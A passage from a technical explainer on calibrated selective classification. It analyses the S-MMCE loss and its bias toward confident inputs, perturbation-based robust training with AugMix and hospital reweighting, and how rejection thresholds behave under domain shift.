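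"Calibrated Selective Classification" proves that, with a universal kernel, the selective maximum mean calibration error (S-MMCE) is zero if and only if the accepted predictions are calibrated. If they are calibrated, confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level, so S-MMCE is zero. If they are not, confidence and accuracy differ at some levels. S-MMCE raises the absolute size of each gap to the power q, so the gaps cannot cancel, and weighting them by a function that is positive at every level gives a positive average. S-MMCE is then positive too, because it is based on the largest weighted average that the kernel's functions of bounded norm can produce. With the Laplacian kernel, S-MMCE is also never larger than the selective calibration error.

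The difficulty is the inner average, the true rate of illness among accepted patients with a given stated risk. Each patient supplies only a single yes or no, and the rate changes whenever the selector accepts a different set of patients. Fisch and colleagues therefore replace the rate with the individual outcome:

$$\text{S-MMCE}_u=\Bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|Y-V|^{q}\,\phi(V)\bigr]\Bigr\|^{1/q}.$$

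This is an upper bound on S-MMCE. At any confidence level, the average squared distance between the outcomes and the stated confidence is at least the squared distance between the average outcome and the stated confidence. Since the Laplacian kernel is positive, larger penalties at each level can only increase the total.

For q = 2, the estimate from a batch of examples is

$$\left(\frac{\sum_{i,j}(y_i-r_i)^2\,(y_j-r_j)^2\,g_i\,g_j\,k(r_i,r_j)}{\sum_{i,j}g_i\,g_j}\right)^{1/2},$$

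where g is 1 for accepted examples and 0 for rejected ones. (Strictly, this estimates the square of the bound.) A pair adds a lot to the total when the selector accepts both examples, their confidences are similar and both are far from their outcomes.

For the four patients, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01. If the selector accepts everyone, the pairs at 0.5 contribute (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, and those at 0.9 contribute (0.01 + 0.01)² = 0.0004. The eight mixed pairs each have a kernel value of 0.135 and together contribute 0.0027. The sum is 0.2531. Dividing by 16 and taking the square root gives 0.126.

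| Accepted patients | Average gap | MMCE | Estimate from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.126 |
| The two at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| The two at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The average gap and MMCE are lowest for the two patients at 0.5, but the bound is lowest for the two at 0.9, whose stated risks are too low.

### The loss used in training

A user also wants a minimum coverage, such as 80%. Gradient-based training cannot minimise the estimate directly under that constraint, because the accept-or-reject decision g jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. Fisch and colleagues replace g with the selector's score s, which varies smoothly. They also drop the denominator because it makes the calculation unstable when a batch contains few accepted examples.

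Without the denominator, the selector could bring the loss to zero by giving every input a score of zero. A logarithmic term prevents this. The loss becomes

$$\lambda_1\left(\sum_{i,j}(y_i-r_i)^2\,(y_j-r_j)^2\,s_i\,s_j\,k(r_i,r_j)\right)^{1/2}-\lambda_2\sum_i\log s_i .$$

The quantity −log s is 0 for a score of 1, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01, and grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Because the formula does not include the target coverage, one set of scores can serve several coverages, each with its own threshold.

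In the final version of the paper, the weights are λ₁ = 1/√n and λ₂ = 0.01/n, where n is the batch size of 1,024 examples. For a batch of four patients, the same formulas give λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.0025. The table shows the loss for several choices of scores.

| Score of the patients at 0.5 | Score of the patients at 0.9 | Pair term | Logarithmic term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.252 | 0 | 0.252 |
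| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.007 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 0.027 | 0.66 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The scores in the last row minimize the total. Scores of 0.01 for everyone nearly eliminate the pair term, but the logarithmic term then raises the total above the minimum. The best scores for patients with a stated risk of 0.9 are 25 times those for patients with a stated risk of 0.5, although the stated risk is accurate only at 0.5.

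### What the upper bound rewards

The theorem about S-MMCE does not carry over to the bound that training minimises, so this result is not due to the small sample. The derivation below follows directly from the formula in Fisch and colleagues' paper, though the paper does not include it.

Consider accepted inputs with stated confidence v and true rate p, and let q = 2. The outcome is 1 with probability p, which costs (1 − v)², and 0 with probability 1 − p, which costs v². The expected penalty is

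$$p(1-v)^2+(1-p)v^2=(p-v)^2+p(1-p).$$

The term (p − v)² is the squared calibration gap, and p(1 − p) is the unpredictability of the outcome, which remains even if the stated confidence is exactly right. The bound reaches zero only if every accepted confidence is 0 or 1 and all of those predictions are correct.

| Stated confidence | True rate | Gap | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
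| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.094 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.1375 |
| 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

A perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a confidence of 0.95 that is right only 85% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.1375. Accuracy at 0.95 would have to fall to 72.5% before the two were equal. The training loss therefore favours confident inputs as well as calibrated ones.

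There is also a problem within a single confidence level. The expected penalty can be rewritten as

$$v(1-v)+(p-v)(1-2v).$$

For a fixed v above 0.5, the expected penalty falls steadily as the true rate p rises, even after p passes v. The loss therefore penalizes overconfident inputs more than calibrated ones, as it should, but penalizes underconfident inputs less. At v = 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.25 whatever the value of p, so the loss contains no information about which of these confidences to trust. Changing q would not help, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1, which makes the expected penalty linear in p for every q.

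The same problem arises in the artificial case that Fisch and colleagues use to illustrate selective calibration, where a marker identifies the inputs whose true rate is 0.2 above the stated probability. At a stated probability of 0.3, a reliable input has an expected loss of 0.21 and an unreliable one 0.29, so the reliable input has the lower loss, as it should. At 0.7, the reliable input's expected loss is again 0.21, but the unreliable one's is 0.13. A selector that minimised the bound would favour the unreliable inputs at every stated probability above 0.5.

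How much this matters depends on the base model. If it is mostly overconfident, as many networks are on shifted data, then rejecting the inputs with the highest loss at each level also removes the least trustworthy confidences. If it is often underconfident, the loss can lead the selector to keep the inputs that a calibrated system should reject.

Like the closely related Brier score, the penalty rewards predictable outcomes as well as calibration. If all accepted inputs had the same confidence, the estimate from the bound would equal their Brier score. Zollo and colleagues remark that the Brier score favours predictions with confidence near 1.

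For accepted inputs with different confidences, the kernel weakens the preference somewhat. Inputs with similar confidences add more to each other's penalties than inputs far apart do, so a crowded confidence level becomes more expensive. Write a for an input's squared error. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that the best scores satisfy

$$s_i\ \propto\ \frac{1}{a_i\sum_j a_j\,s_j\,k(r_i,r_j)},$$

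as long as no score reaches 1. Suppose that 95% of patients have a stated risk of 2% and the rest have one of 30%, and that both figures are accurate. The expected penalties are 0.0196 and 0.21. If the kernel ignored the distance between confidences, the best score at 2% would be about eleven times the score at 30%. With the Laplacian kernel it is about four times as high. But the order is the same, so a threshold would still reject the patients at 30% first.

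When Fisch and colleagues applied a trained selector to lung scans from another hospital, it evidently did more than pick the most predictable patients. The scans it accepted had a spread of predicted risks close to that of all the scans, whereas a confidence threshold accepted mainly the scans with the lowest predicted risk.

The derivation describes the scores that would minimise the loss if each could vary freely, so the finding does not refute it. A real selector computes its scores from a few inputs after limited training, and the outlier scores may have outweighed the stated risk. The experiment also trained the selector on reweighted data from many hospitals. Fisch and colleagues did not test which of these factors kept the spread so wide, and the comparison covers a single set of 1,337 scans. It shows that the preference for confident inputs need not dominate in practice, though the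 preference may still be present.

In Zollo and colleagues' tests without a shift between validation and test data, training with S-MMCE sometimes raised the calibration error. However, these tests do not isolate the effect of the bound, because the systems also recalibrated the base model.

The original MMCE does not have this bias in large samples. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) writes the squared MMCE as an average over two independent draws. For two patients with rates p₁ and p₂ and stated risks v₁ and v₂, the expected product of their errors is (p₁ − v₁)(p₂ − v₂). Randomness in the outcomes adds nothing to this expectation because the two outcomes are independent. A selective loss built from signed errors would therefore measure calibration more directly, but would give up the powers that Fisch and colleagues found easier to optimise.

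### Keeping coverage up

Zollo and colleagues raise a separate objection to the logarithmic term, which they found unstable in their initial experiments and sensitive to its weight. They give no figures, but between the two versions of Fisch and colleagues' paper, the weight of the logarithmic term relative to the pair term rose tenfold.

In theory, this change should matter little. By the condition for the best scores, multiplying λ₂ by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves their order unchanged, as long as no score reaches 1. A threshold set afterwards would accept the same inputs. If all inputs had the same confidence and a squared error of 0.1, the best score with the final weights would be about 0.003. Only a score's rank among the others is meaningful, so 0.003 does not mean a 0.3% chance that the confidence is right. Training may also stop before the scores settle, and then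 the weight could affect their order too.

Zollo and colleagues replaced the logarithmic term with a squared penalty on the average score:

$$\left(\beta-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\right)^2.$$

Here β is the target coverage. If β is 0.8 and the average score is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. They weighted the penalty by 32 in tests without shift and by 8 in tests with shift, and they report that training is stable for any sufficiently large weight.

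The logarithmic penalty applies to each input and becomes very large when any input's score is near zero. The squared penalty depends only on the average score, so with a target of 0.5, a selector can give half the inputs a score of 1 and the other half 0 without incurring this penalty.

The squared penalty also ties training to one coverage. Zollo and colleagues consider this appropriate because no single ranking of inputs is best for calibration at every coverage. A user who wants several coverages must train several selectors or use one at coverages it was not trained for. In their tests under shift, Zollo and colleagues trained each selector with a target of 50% and measured its results at coverages from 50% to 100%.

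## How do simulated perturbations stand in for unknown domains?

A selector trained on one hospital's scans learns which kinds of scans the base model's confidence is wrong on at that hospital. At the next hospital, the confidence may be wrong on different kinds of scans, and nobody has labelled scans from there yet. Fisch and colleagues therefore simulate the shift by altering their labelled examples in many different ways, then train the selector on the altered versions. The labels stay valid because a slightly rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so they can measure the calibration error on every altered version.

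### The training loop

Training repeats five steps.

1. Draw 32 perturbations at random from the perturbation family.
2. Apply each one to a whole sample of 1,024 labelled examples and run the base model on the result.
3. In each of the 32 perturbed samples, set a temporary threshold that accepts the target share of examples, and measure the selective calibration error.
4. Keep the four samples with the largest error.
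5. Average the training loss over those four samples and adjust the selector's weights slightly to reduce it.

Fisch and colleagues train the selector in five passes of 50,000 perturbed samples each, or about 7,800 updates. Step 4 keeps only one sample in eight, so about 31,000 of the 250,000 affect the selector. Because the base model never changes, an engineer can compute its outputs on the perturbed samples in advance. The code released by Fisch and colleagues stores these precomputed outputs in one block per perturbation.

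Step 3 sorts samples by the ordinary binned calibration error. This error can jump, but the jumps do no harm because the procedure uses it only for sorting. Unlike the training loss in step 5, it does not inherently favor confident inputs. If one selector must work at several coverage levels, step 3 instead ranks the samples by the area under the curve of calibration error against coverage.

The temporary thresholds are used only during training. The final threshold comes from unlabelled tuning data, not from the perturbations.

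### One perturbation for a whole sample

All 1,024 images in a sample receive the same perturbation. Giving each image its own random perturbation would be simpler, but opposite errors can then cancel, as they did between groups of patients. If predictions made with 0.7 confidence on photographs are right 50% of the time after one perturbation and 90% after another, a sample with equal numbers of both shows no gap between confidence and accuracy. A single perturbation also imitates a new domain better, because a new scanner affects every scan a hospital takes.

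The grouping matters less for the loss in step 5. Write a for an input's squared error and s for its score, and suppose that all inputs have the same confidence. The kernel is then 1 for every pair, and the pair term becomes

$$\lambda_1\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\,s_i\,s_j\Bigr)^{1/2}=\lambda_1\sum_i a_i\,s_i .$$

This is a plain sum over inputs, so its total over all samples is the same however the engineer divides the inputs among them. When confidences differ, the kernel makes the total depend somewhat on the grouping, but the grouping mainly affects step 3, where it determines which samples count as the worst.

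### Training for the worst case

Steps 3 and 4 come from distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst distribution in a set of candidates instead of for their average. If L₁ to L₃₂ are the losses on the perturbed samples, ordinary training minimises their mean, and strict worst-case training minimises the largest. Fisch and colleagues do something in between:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst four}}L_i(g).$$

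Here is an invented batch of six perturbed samples, of which training keeps the worst two. The columns give the selective calibration error of the current selector and two possible replacements.

| Perturbation | Current selector | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Slight shear | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
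| Equalised brightness | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Inverted bright pixels | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Inverted bright pixels, then shear | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| **Mean of all six** | 0.11 | 0.093 | 0.10 |
| **Mean of the worst two** | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A is better on average. It improves four samples on which the base model was already fairly well calibrated and does nothing for the other two. Worst-case training selects B. If the new domain resembles the last row, B's error is 0.15 and A's is 0.21.

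Fisch and colleagues say they concentrate on the worst few perturbations because many perturbations hardly affect the base model. Keeping the worst four instead of only the worst one also reduces the influence of chance. At 80% coverage, a sample has about 819 accepted examples in 15 bins, or about 55 per bin. With so few per bin, random variation in outcomes would give even a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 an average gap of about 0.04 between confidence and accuracy.

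Worst-case training can also waste effort on samples where no selector can help. For example, if a perturbation makes the base model overstate every confidence by the same amount, that sample will stay among the worst four and displace others from which the selector could learn.

Earlier uses of the technique often took a short list of known subgroups, such as patients of different ages, as the candidate distributions. Here each perturbation defines a candidate, and chaining simple operations produces a very large number of them.

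### Image operations chained at random

For photographs, the perturbation family comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, who designed it for training image classifiers. AugMix builds an altered image as follows:

- It draws three chains, each with one to three simple operations such as rotating, shearing, shifting, reducing the number of colour levels (posterizing) or inverting the brightest pixels (solarizing).
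- It applies each chain to a copy of the original and blends the three results with random weights.
- It blends that mixture with the original, again with a random weight.

Suppose the three chains get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original gets 0.4 in the final blend. Each pixel is then 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second and 12% third. On average, the original makes up half of the final image. Blending helps because long chains of operations soon make a picture unrecognisable, whereas a blend can vary a lot and still show the same object. A selector needs the object to stay recognisable, because a label that no longer fits the picture would look like an error by the base model.

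The individual operations in AugMix are mild. At a severity setting of 3, the code file that Google (2019) published keeps rotations below nine degrees and shifts within three pixels on a 32-pixel-wide photograph. The variety comes from combining the operations. Nine operations give 819 different chains of up to three steps, and about 92 million sets of three chains, before counting variations in strengths and weights.

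Hendrycks and colleagues wanted this variety because networks tend to memorise particular distortions. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on some kinds of blur did poorly on others. Their method also includes a loss that trains a classifier to give similar answers for an image and its altered versions, but this loss has no role when the base model is fixed.

### Did the training include the test's contrast corruption?

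Fisch and colleagues test their selector on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and altered contrast to standard test photographs. If the selector was trained on one of these corruptions, its result on that corruption is weak evidence of how it would perform on unknown domains. The paper is inconsistent about whether this happened. It gives contrast as an example of an AugMix operation, alongside rotation and shear, but also states that the selector was not trained on any form of the test corruptions.

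Standard AugMix would fit the second statement. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because they overlap with the test corruptions, and they used no noise or blur. Google's file has a comment about this overlap above each of the four operations and omits them from the shorter of its two lists. MosaicML's *AugMix*, a version for a widely available software library, also offers a full set with contrast and a "safe" set without it.

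The shorter list includes autocontrast, which stretches an image's pixel values to the full range, and "contrast" in the paper may be short for this. But the full list is easy to use by accident, and one modified copy of Google's file uses it by default. Neither the paper nor the instructions that Fisch and colleagues published with their code list the operations, so it remains unclear which list they used.

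This makes little difference, because even the full list of perturbations would directly duplicate only two of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, contrast and brightness, and the selector reduced calibration error on all 15.

A more serious problem is that operations with different names can have similar effects. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on blends of shifted copies of photographs. These classifiers did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean photographs, though none had been trained on it. A blend of shifted copies looks like blur. Solarizing resembles impulse noise, because both put bright, wrongly coloured pixels into the picture.

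Mintun and colleagues measured such similarity by averaging the output of a network's last hidden layer over a set of altered images, then comparing the averages for training operations with those for test corruptions. They trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the classifier's error tended to be lower when the nearest training alteration was closer to the corruption (a rank correlation above 0.6).

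They then built new test sets from corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones, with strengths that made them equally hard for a classifier with standard training. The table gives error rates, including those for Patch Gaussian, a narrower method that adds noise to square patches of an image.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Unlike corruptions, ImageNet | CIFAR-10-C | Unlike corruptions, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
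| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 23.8% |

On ImageNet, the benefit of AugMix shrinks from 8.9 percentage points on the usual corruptions to 5.3 on dissimilar ones. Patch Gaussian does as well as AugMix on the usual corruptions but loses nearly all of its benefit on the dissimilar ones. Training on a broader range of perturbations therefore helps, but part of the apparent robustness to unknown corruptions comes from their similarity to the training perturbations.

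These figures are error rates of classifiers trained on altered images. In the main experiments of Fisch and colleagues, only the selector trains on such images, and the goal is better calibration rather than a lower error rate. Still, their selector was tested on the same corruptions, and its density and outlier scores come from the same layer that Mintun and colleagues used to measure similarity. The selector's benefit therefore probably also shrinks on corruptions unlike the alterations it was trained on.

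Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. Fisch and colleagues partly do this by choosing their settings on held-out types of perturbation as well as held-out images.

### Reweighting hospitals

For the lung task, Fisch and colleagues leave every scan unchanged and vary how many come from each hospital. A lung scan is a three-dimensional image in which a doctor looks for small abnormalities, and inverting its bright pixels would not obviously imitate anything. The 6,282 training scans come from 33 hospitals in the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study. Each perturbation gives every hospital a random weight and draws a new sample according to the weights, so one sample might consist mainly of scans from three hospitals that hardly appear in another.

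Suppose a base model assigns a 30% risk to patients from three hospitals, where the true rates among these patients are 20%, 30% and 40%. With equal weights, the average rate is 30% and the model looks calibrated. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the rate becomes

$$0.1\times 20\%+0.2\times 30\%+0.7\times 40\%=36\%,$$

and a gap of six percentage points appears. The reweighting exposes errors that cancelled in the original mixture. To reduce the gap, the selector has to pick out the patients for whom 30% is too low without knowing which hospital a scan comes from.

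The example also shows a limit of the method, since the average stays between 20% and 40% whatever the weights. Reweighting cannot imitate a hospital where half of these patients develop cancer, or one with a type of scan that none of the 33 hospitals used. This matters for the actual test because the trial used low-dose scans of people in screening programmes, while the test scans from Massachusetts General Hospital include any type of chest CT. Fisch and colleagues call this perturbation family relatively weak and limited by the diversity of the trial's hospitals.

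The amount of data is another constraint. The average hospital supplied about 190 scans, so a sample of 1,024 that comes mostly from two hospitals must repeat many scans several times. It therefore contains less information than 1,024 distinct scans would, and its calibration error is noisier.

### How much does each part contribute?

Fisch and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-10-C, removing parts of the method to see what they contribute. They compared four ways of training the selector: on unaltered photographs, with a separate perturbation for each photograph, with one perturbation per sample and updates on all samples, and with the full procedure, which keeps only the worst four samples.

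Training the selector without perturbations moderately reduced calibration error on the corrupted test photographs. Adding perturbations of any kind made the selector much better. Using one perturbation per sample and keeping only the worst samples each improved it slightly further.

It makes sense that the selector learns something from unaltered photographs, since any large collection contains odd pictures on which the base model is overconfident, and corrupted photographs may be odd in some of the same ways. The small gain from using one perturbation per sample fits the calculation above, in which the grouping hardly affects the loss. Keeping only the worst samples may add little because samples with large errors already contribute most to the average loss and so have more influence on ordinary training.

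An engineer could therefore skip steps 3 and 4, which Fisch and colleagues mark as partly optional, and lose little on photographs like these. The ablation covers only one dataset and one perturbation family, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for the lung scans. Worst-case training might matter more there, because a few unusual hospitals could have little effect on an average over 33.

### When does the selector carry over?

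Fog and rotation look nothing alike, so a selector trained on rotated photographs can help with foggy ones only if both leave the same traces in the numbers it receives. Write m for those numbers, which include the stated confidence. The method assumes that

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{correct}\mid m)\approx P_{\text{simulated}}(\text{correct}\mid m).$$

For example, suppose the base model is right on only 70% of perturbed training photographs with a confidence of 0.95 and a large distance from familiar examples. The selector learns to give such photographs a low score. If the model is also right on about 70% of foggy photographs with the same confidence and distance, the low score is appropriate for them too, even though the selector was never trained on fog. Requiring accuracy to match in this way is less demanding than requiring simulated and real images to look alike, which is an argument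 for giving the selector a short list of numbers instead of pixels.

Fisch and colleagues hope that a broad set of simulated shifts will make the selector work on new ones, but they concede that nothing guarantees this.

A real shift can change the outcomes without changing the inputs, as in the earlier example of a better sepsis treatment. A selector cannot learn about such shifts from perturbations that preserve labels, because these always pair an altered input with its original outcome.

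The numbers can also change without any loss of reliability. If a new scanner makes every scan look unusual, a selector trained to reject unusual scans may reject some unnecessarily.

The selector's inputs may fall outside the range covered by the perturbed samples, in which case its score is a guess. A hospital could check for this without labels by comparing the selector's inputs on its own patients' scans with those from training. A close match would still not prove that predictions with the same selector inputs are equally reliable in both settings.

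A perturbation family is hard to construct for some tasks. Fisch and colleagues define theirs by hand for each task, and note that image operations do not carry over to other kinds of data, or necessarily even to other image tasks. For example, rotation has no clear equivalent for a table of blood test results, and a colour change that is harmless in a photograph of a cat may alter the diagnosis in a stained tissue sample.

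They expect better automatic tools for altering data to widen the choice of perturbations, and these tools would fit into step 1 without changing the rest of the procedure. For example, an image generator could make a scan look as if it came from another make of scanner. But the original label would apply to the new image only if the generator neither removed a tumour nor added one. Otherwise, the selector would learn to treat accurate confidence estimates as unreliable.

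## How is the rejection threshold chosen, and does it survive a change of domain?

A trained selector only scores inputs, so the system also needs a threshold to decide which ones to reject. Fisch and colleagues set the threshold from the target coverage, which is the share of inputs the user wants answered. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the largest value that at least 80% of the scores in a sample meet or exceed. In a sample of 1,000 different scores, that is the 800th highest.

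The method applies this formula at two points, to different data and for different purposes, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Thresholds during training and after it

During training, each perturbed sample gets a temporary threshold, which is used only to find the samples with the largest calibration error. With 1,024 examples per sample and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 820th highest score. The training loss is computed from the scores of all 1,024 examples in each of the worst samples, including those below the threshold.

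The engineer computes the final threshold once, after training, from unlabelled, unperturbed tuning data. Fisch and colleagues advise drawing these data from the domain in which the system will work, if possible. In their own experiments, they set the threshold using the test data with the labels removed. They did the same for rival methods, such as rejecting by confidence or by distance from the training data, so the comparison at equal coverage is fair. But this also guaranteed that coverage would match the target. A hospital that has just adopted a model has no sample of its own inputs on the first day from which to set the threshold.

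The perturbations therefore affect the final threshold only through the scores. Suppose that a selector trained on perturbed photographs gives blurred photographs a score of about 0.2 and sharp ones at least 0.5, and that the target coverage is 70%. If 30% of the tuning photographs are blurred, the threshold is about 0.5 and the system rejects the blurred ones. If all of them are blurred, the threshold is near 0.2 and the system accepts 70% of them, even though the selector still gives them low scores.

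Fisch and colleagues aim for the lowest coverage the user allows. They note that this isn't always the best choice, since accepting more inputs can lower the calibration error, but they found it works well in practice.

### How close does coverage come to the target?

A threshold from a finite sample will miss the target slightly. If n is the number of tuning examples and e is the shortfall, Fisch and colleagues prove that

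$$P(\text{true coverage}\le \text{target}-e)\ \le\ \exp(-2ne^2).$$

With 1,000 tuning examples, the chance that coverage falls at least five percentage points short is at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The table gives the bound for other cases.

| Tuning examples | 2 points short | 5 points short | 10 points short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 5,000 | 1.8% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

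Suppose the target coverage is 80%, and consider the score that exactly 75% of future inputs will reach. Coverage can fall to 75% or less only if the threshold is at least as high as that score. Since at least 80% of the tuning examples reach the threshold by definition, at least 80% must also reach that score. The sample share is then at least five points above the true share, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the bound.

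Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, so the real risk is smaller. For a target of 80% and 1,000 examples, the chance of a five-point shortfall is about 0.01% by exact calculation.

A user who needs to accept at least 80% of inputs can aim higher on the tuning data. Setting the bound to 5% with 1,000 examples gives a margin of 3.9 points, so a threshold that accepts 84% of the tuning data will accept at least 80% of future inputs with a probability of 95%. Fisch and colleagues mention conformal prediction and related methods as existing ways to make this correction. Rabanser and Papernot recommend conservative thresholds based on confidence intervals, and suggest averaging thresholds over several splits of the data to make them less variable.

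The formula accounts only for shortfalls, but an excess also matters for selective calibration, because the error can rise when the system accepts either too many or too few inputs.

The bound limits the error in coverage but does not limit calibration error. It would hold equally well if the selector were a random number generator. The system would still accept about 80% of inputs, but they would be a random selection with the same calibration error as the full set. The bound also assumes that the tuning examples are drawn independently from the population the system will serve, so it no longer applies if they come from one hospital and the patients from another.

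### What happens when the scores fall?

An example with normally distributed scores shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that scores on the source data, meaning data like those the system was built on, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every score is lower by 1 in a new domain and by 2 in a harder one. Suppose also that, in every domain, a confidence estimate is unreliable exactly when its score is below −1. Then 16% of inputs have unreliable confidence estimates in the source domain, 50% in the new domain and 84% in the harder one.

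The user wants 90% coverage. Each cell in the table shows the coverage and, in brackets, the share of accepted inputs whose confidence is unreliable.

| How the engineer sets the threshold | Source | Scores lower by 1 | Scores lower by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on source data (−1.28) | 90% (7%) | 61% (18%) | 24% (33%) |
| Once, on an equal mix of source data and data with scores lower by 1 (−1.94) | 97% (14%) | 83% (39%) | 48% (67%) |
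| Again in each domain (−1.28, −2.28, −3.28) | 90% (7%) | 90% (44%) | 90% (82%) |

The threshold set on the source data to accept 90% of inputs accepts fewer as the domains get harder. It accepts only 61% or 24% of inputs there, but many of the additional inputs it rejects should be rejected.

Including perturbed data when setting the threshold makes the system less cautious. The perturbed inputs have lower scores, so the threshold has to drop to −1.94 for 90% of the mixture to pass. The system then accepts more inputs in every domain, and even on the source data the unreliable share doubles from 7% to 14%. Perturbed data belongs in the selector's training, where the selector learns to recognize untrustworthy confidence estimates, and not in the data used to set a coverage-based threshold.

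Recomputing the threshold in each domain keeps the acceptance rate at the 90% target. In the hardest domain, however, 82% of the accepted inputs have unreliable confidence estimates, barely below the 84% among all inputs. The system has to accept 90% of inputs there, but only 16% have reliable estimates.

The experiments of Fisch and colleagues correspond to the last row. Each method has to choose the same share of the same data, so the experiments can show that the selector ranks inputs well within a new domain, but not that a given score means the same thing in two domains. A hospital that keeps an old threshold relies on the score having the same meaning in both.

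The better rule depends partly on who handles the rejected inputs. If two radiologists can review at most 10% of the scans, a threshold that rejects 76% is unworkable. But the fall in coverage is also useful information, and an engineer can detect it without labels by running the old threshold alongside the new one. Coverage alone can't establish whether the confidences are good, because the selector may react to a harmless change or miss a harmful one.

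### Setting the threshold by error instead

A user who cares about the reliability of the accepted confidences could set a limit on calibration error and let coverage vary. Measuring calibration error requires labels, which the new domain lacks, but perturbed examples keep their original labels. An engineer could therefore perturb labelled examples that the selector has not trained on and choose the loosest threshold that keeps the calibration error within the limit on every perturbation.

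The following invented table shows coverage and calibration error for five thresholds. The limit is 0.05.

| Threshold | Small rotation | Fewer colour levels | Inverted bright pixels | Within the limit on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97%, error 0.03 | 93%, error 0.07 | 85%, error 0.14 | no |
| 0.4 | 92%, error 0.03 | 84%, error 0.04 | 64%, error 0.09 | no |
| 0.5 | 88%, error 0.02 | 76%, error 0.06 | 52%, error 0.05 | no |
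| 0.6 | 81%, error 0.02 | 66%, error 0.04 | 40%, error 0.04 | yes |
| 0.8 | 60%, error 0.02 | 41%, error 0.03 | 15%, error 0.06 | no |

The rule selects a threshold of 0.6. Coverage then ranges from 81% on slightly rotated photographs to 40% on those with inverted pixels. If the threshold were instead set separately for each perturbation to reach 85% coverage, it would be 0.2 for the inverted photographs, with an error of 0.14. Harder data raise a threshold chosen to limit error but lower one chosen to maintain coverage.

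The calibration error in the table does not fall steadily as the threshold rises. With fewer colour levels, it increases from 0.04 to 0.06 between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, as can happen when the newly rejected inputs had errors that cancelled those of the remaining inputs. An engineer therefore has to check each candidate threshold on all the perturbations. The loosest acceptable thresholds for the three perturbations taken separately are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, but at the strictest of these, 0.5, the error with fewer colour levels is over the limit.

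Under this rule, one severe perturbation can set the threshold for every patient. If the base model's confidence is always too high under that perturbation, no threshold will pass and the system has to reject everything. The choice of perturbation family therefore determines how many patients get an answer. There are also too many possible chains of image operations to try them all, so "every perturbation" can only mean every one the engineer has tried.

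Small samples also inflate the measured calibration error. If 300 perfectly calibrated accepted examples with confidences near 0.8 are sorted into 12 bins of 25, they will show an average gap of about 0.06 by chance, which is already over the limit in the table. A strict threshold leaves few accepted examples, so its calibration error can look high even when those examples are well calibrated.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

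Chance can also make a bad threshold look good. Suppose an engineer tries 20 thresholds, all slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of appearing within it. If the results were independent, at least one would appear safe 64% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same inputs, so their results tend to agree and the actual probability is lower, though still well above 5%.

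Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured the effect when the threshold is chosen to keep the error rate under a limit. They simulated detectors with 200 labelled tuning examples and chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was at most 5%. The true error rate among accepted inputs then exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. This is only partly due to searching over thresholds. The rule also leaves no safety margin, because it picks a threshold whose observed error rate is close to the limit, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

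A general remedy comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It works in three steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled tuning data.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its true error is over the limit, and compute a p-value, which measures how surprising such good results would be if the hypothesis were true.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.

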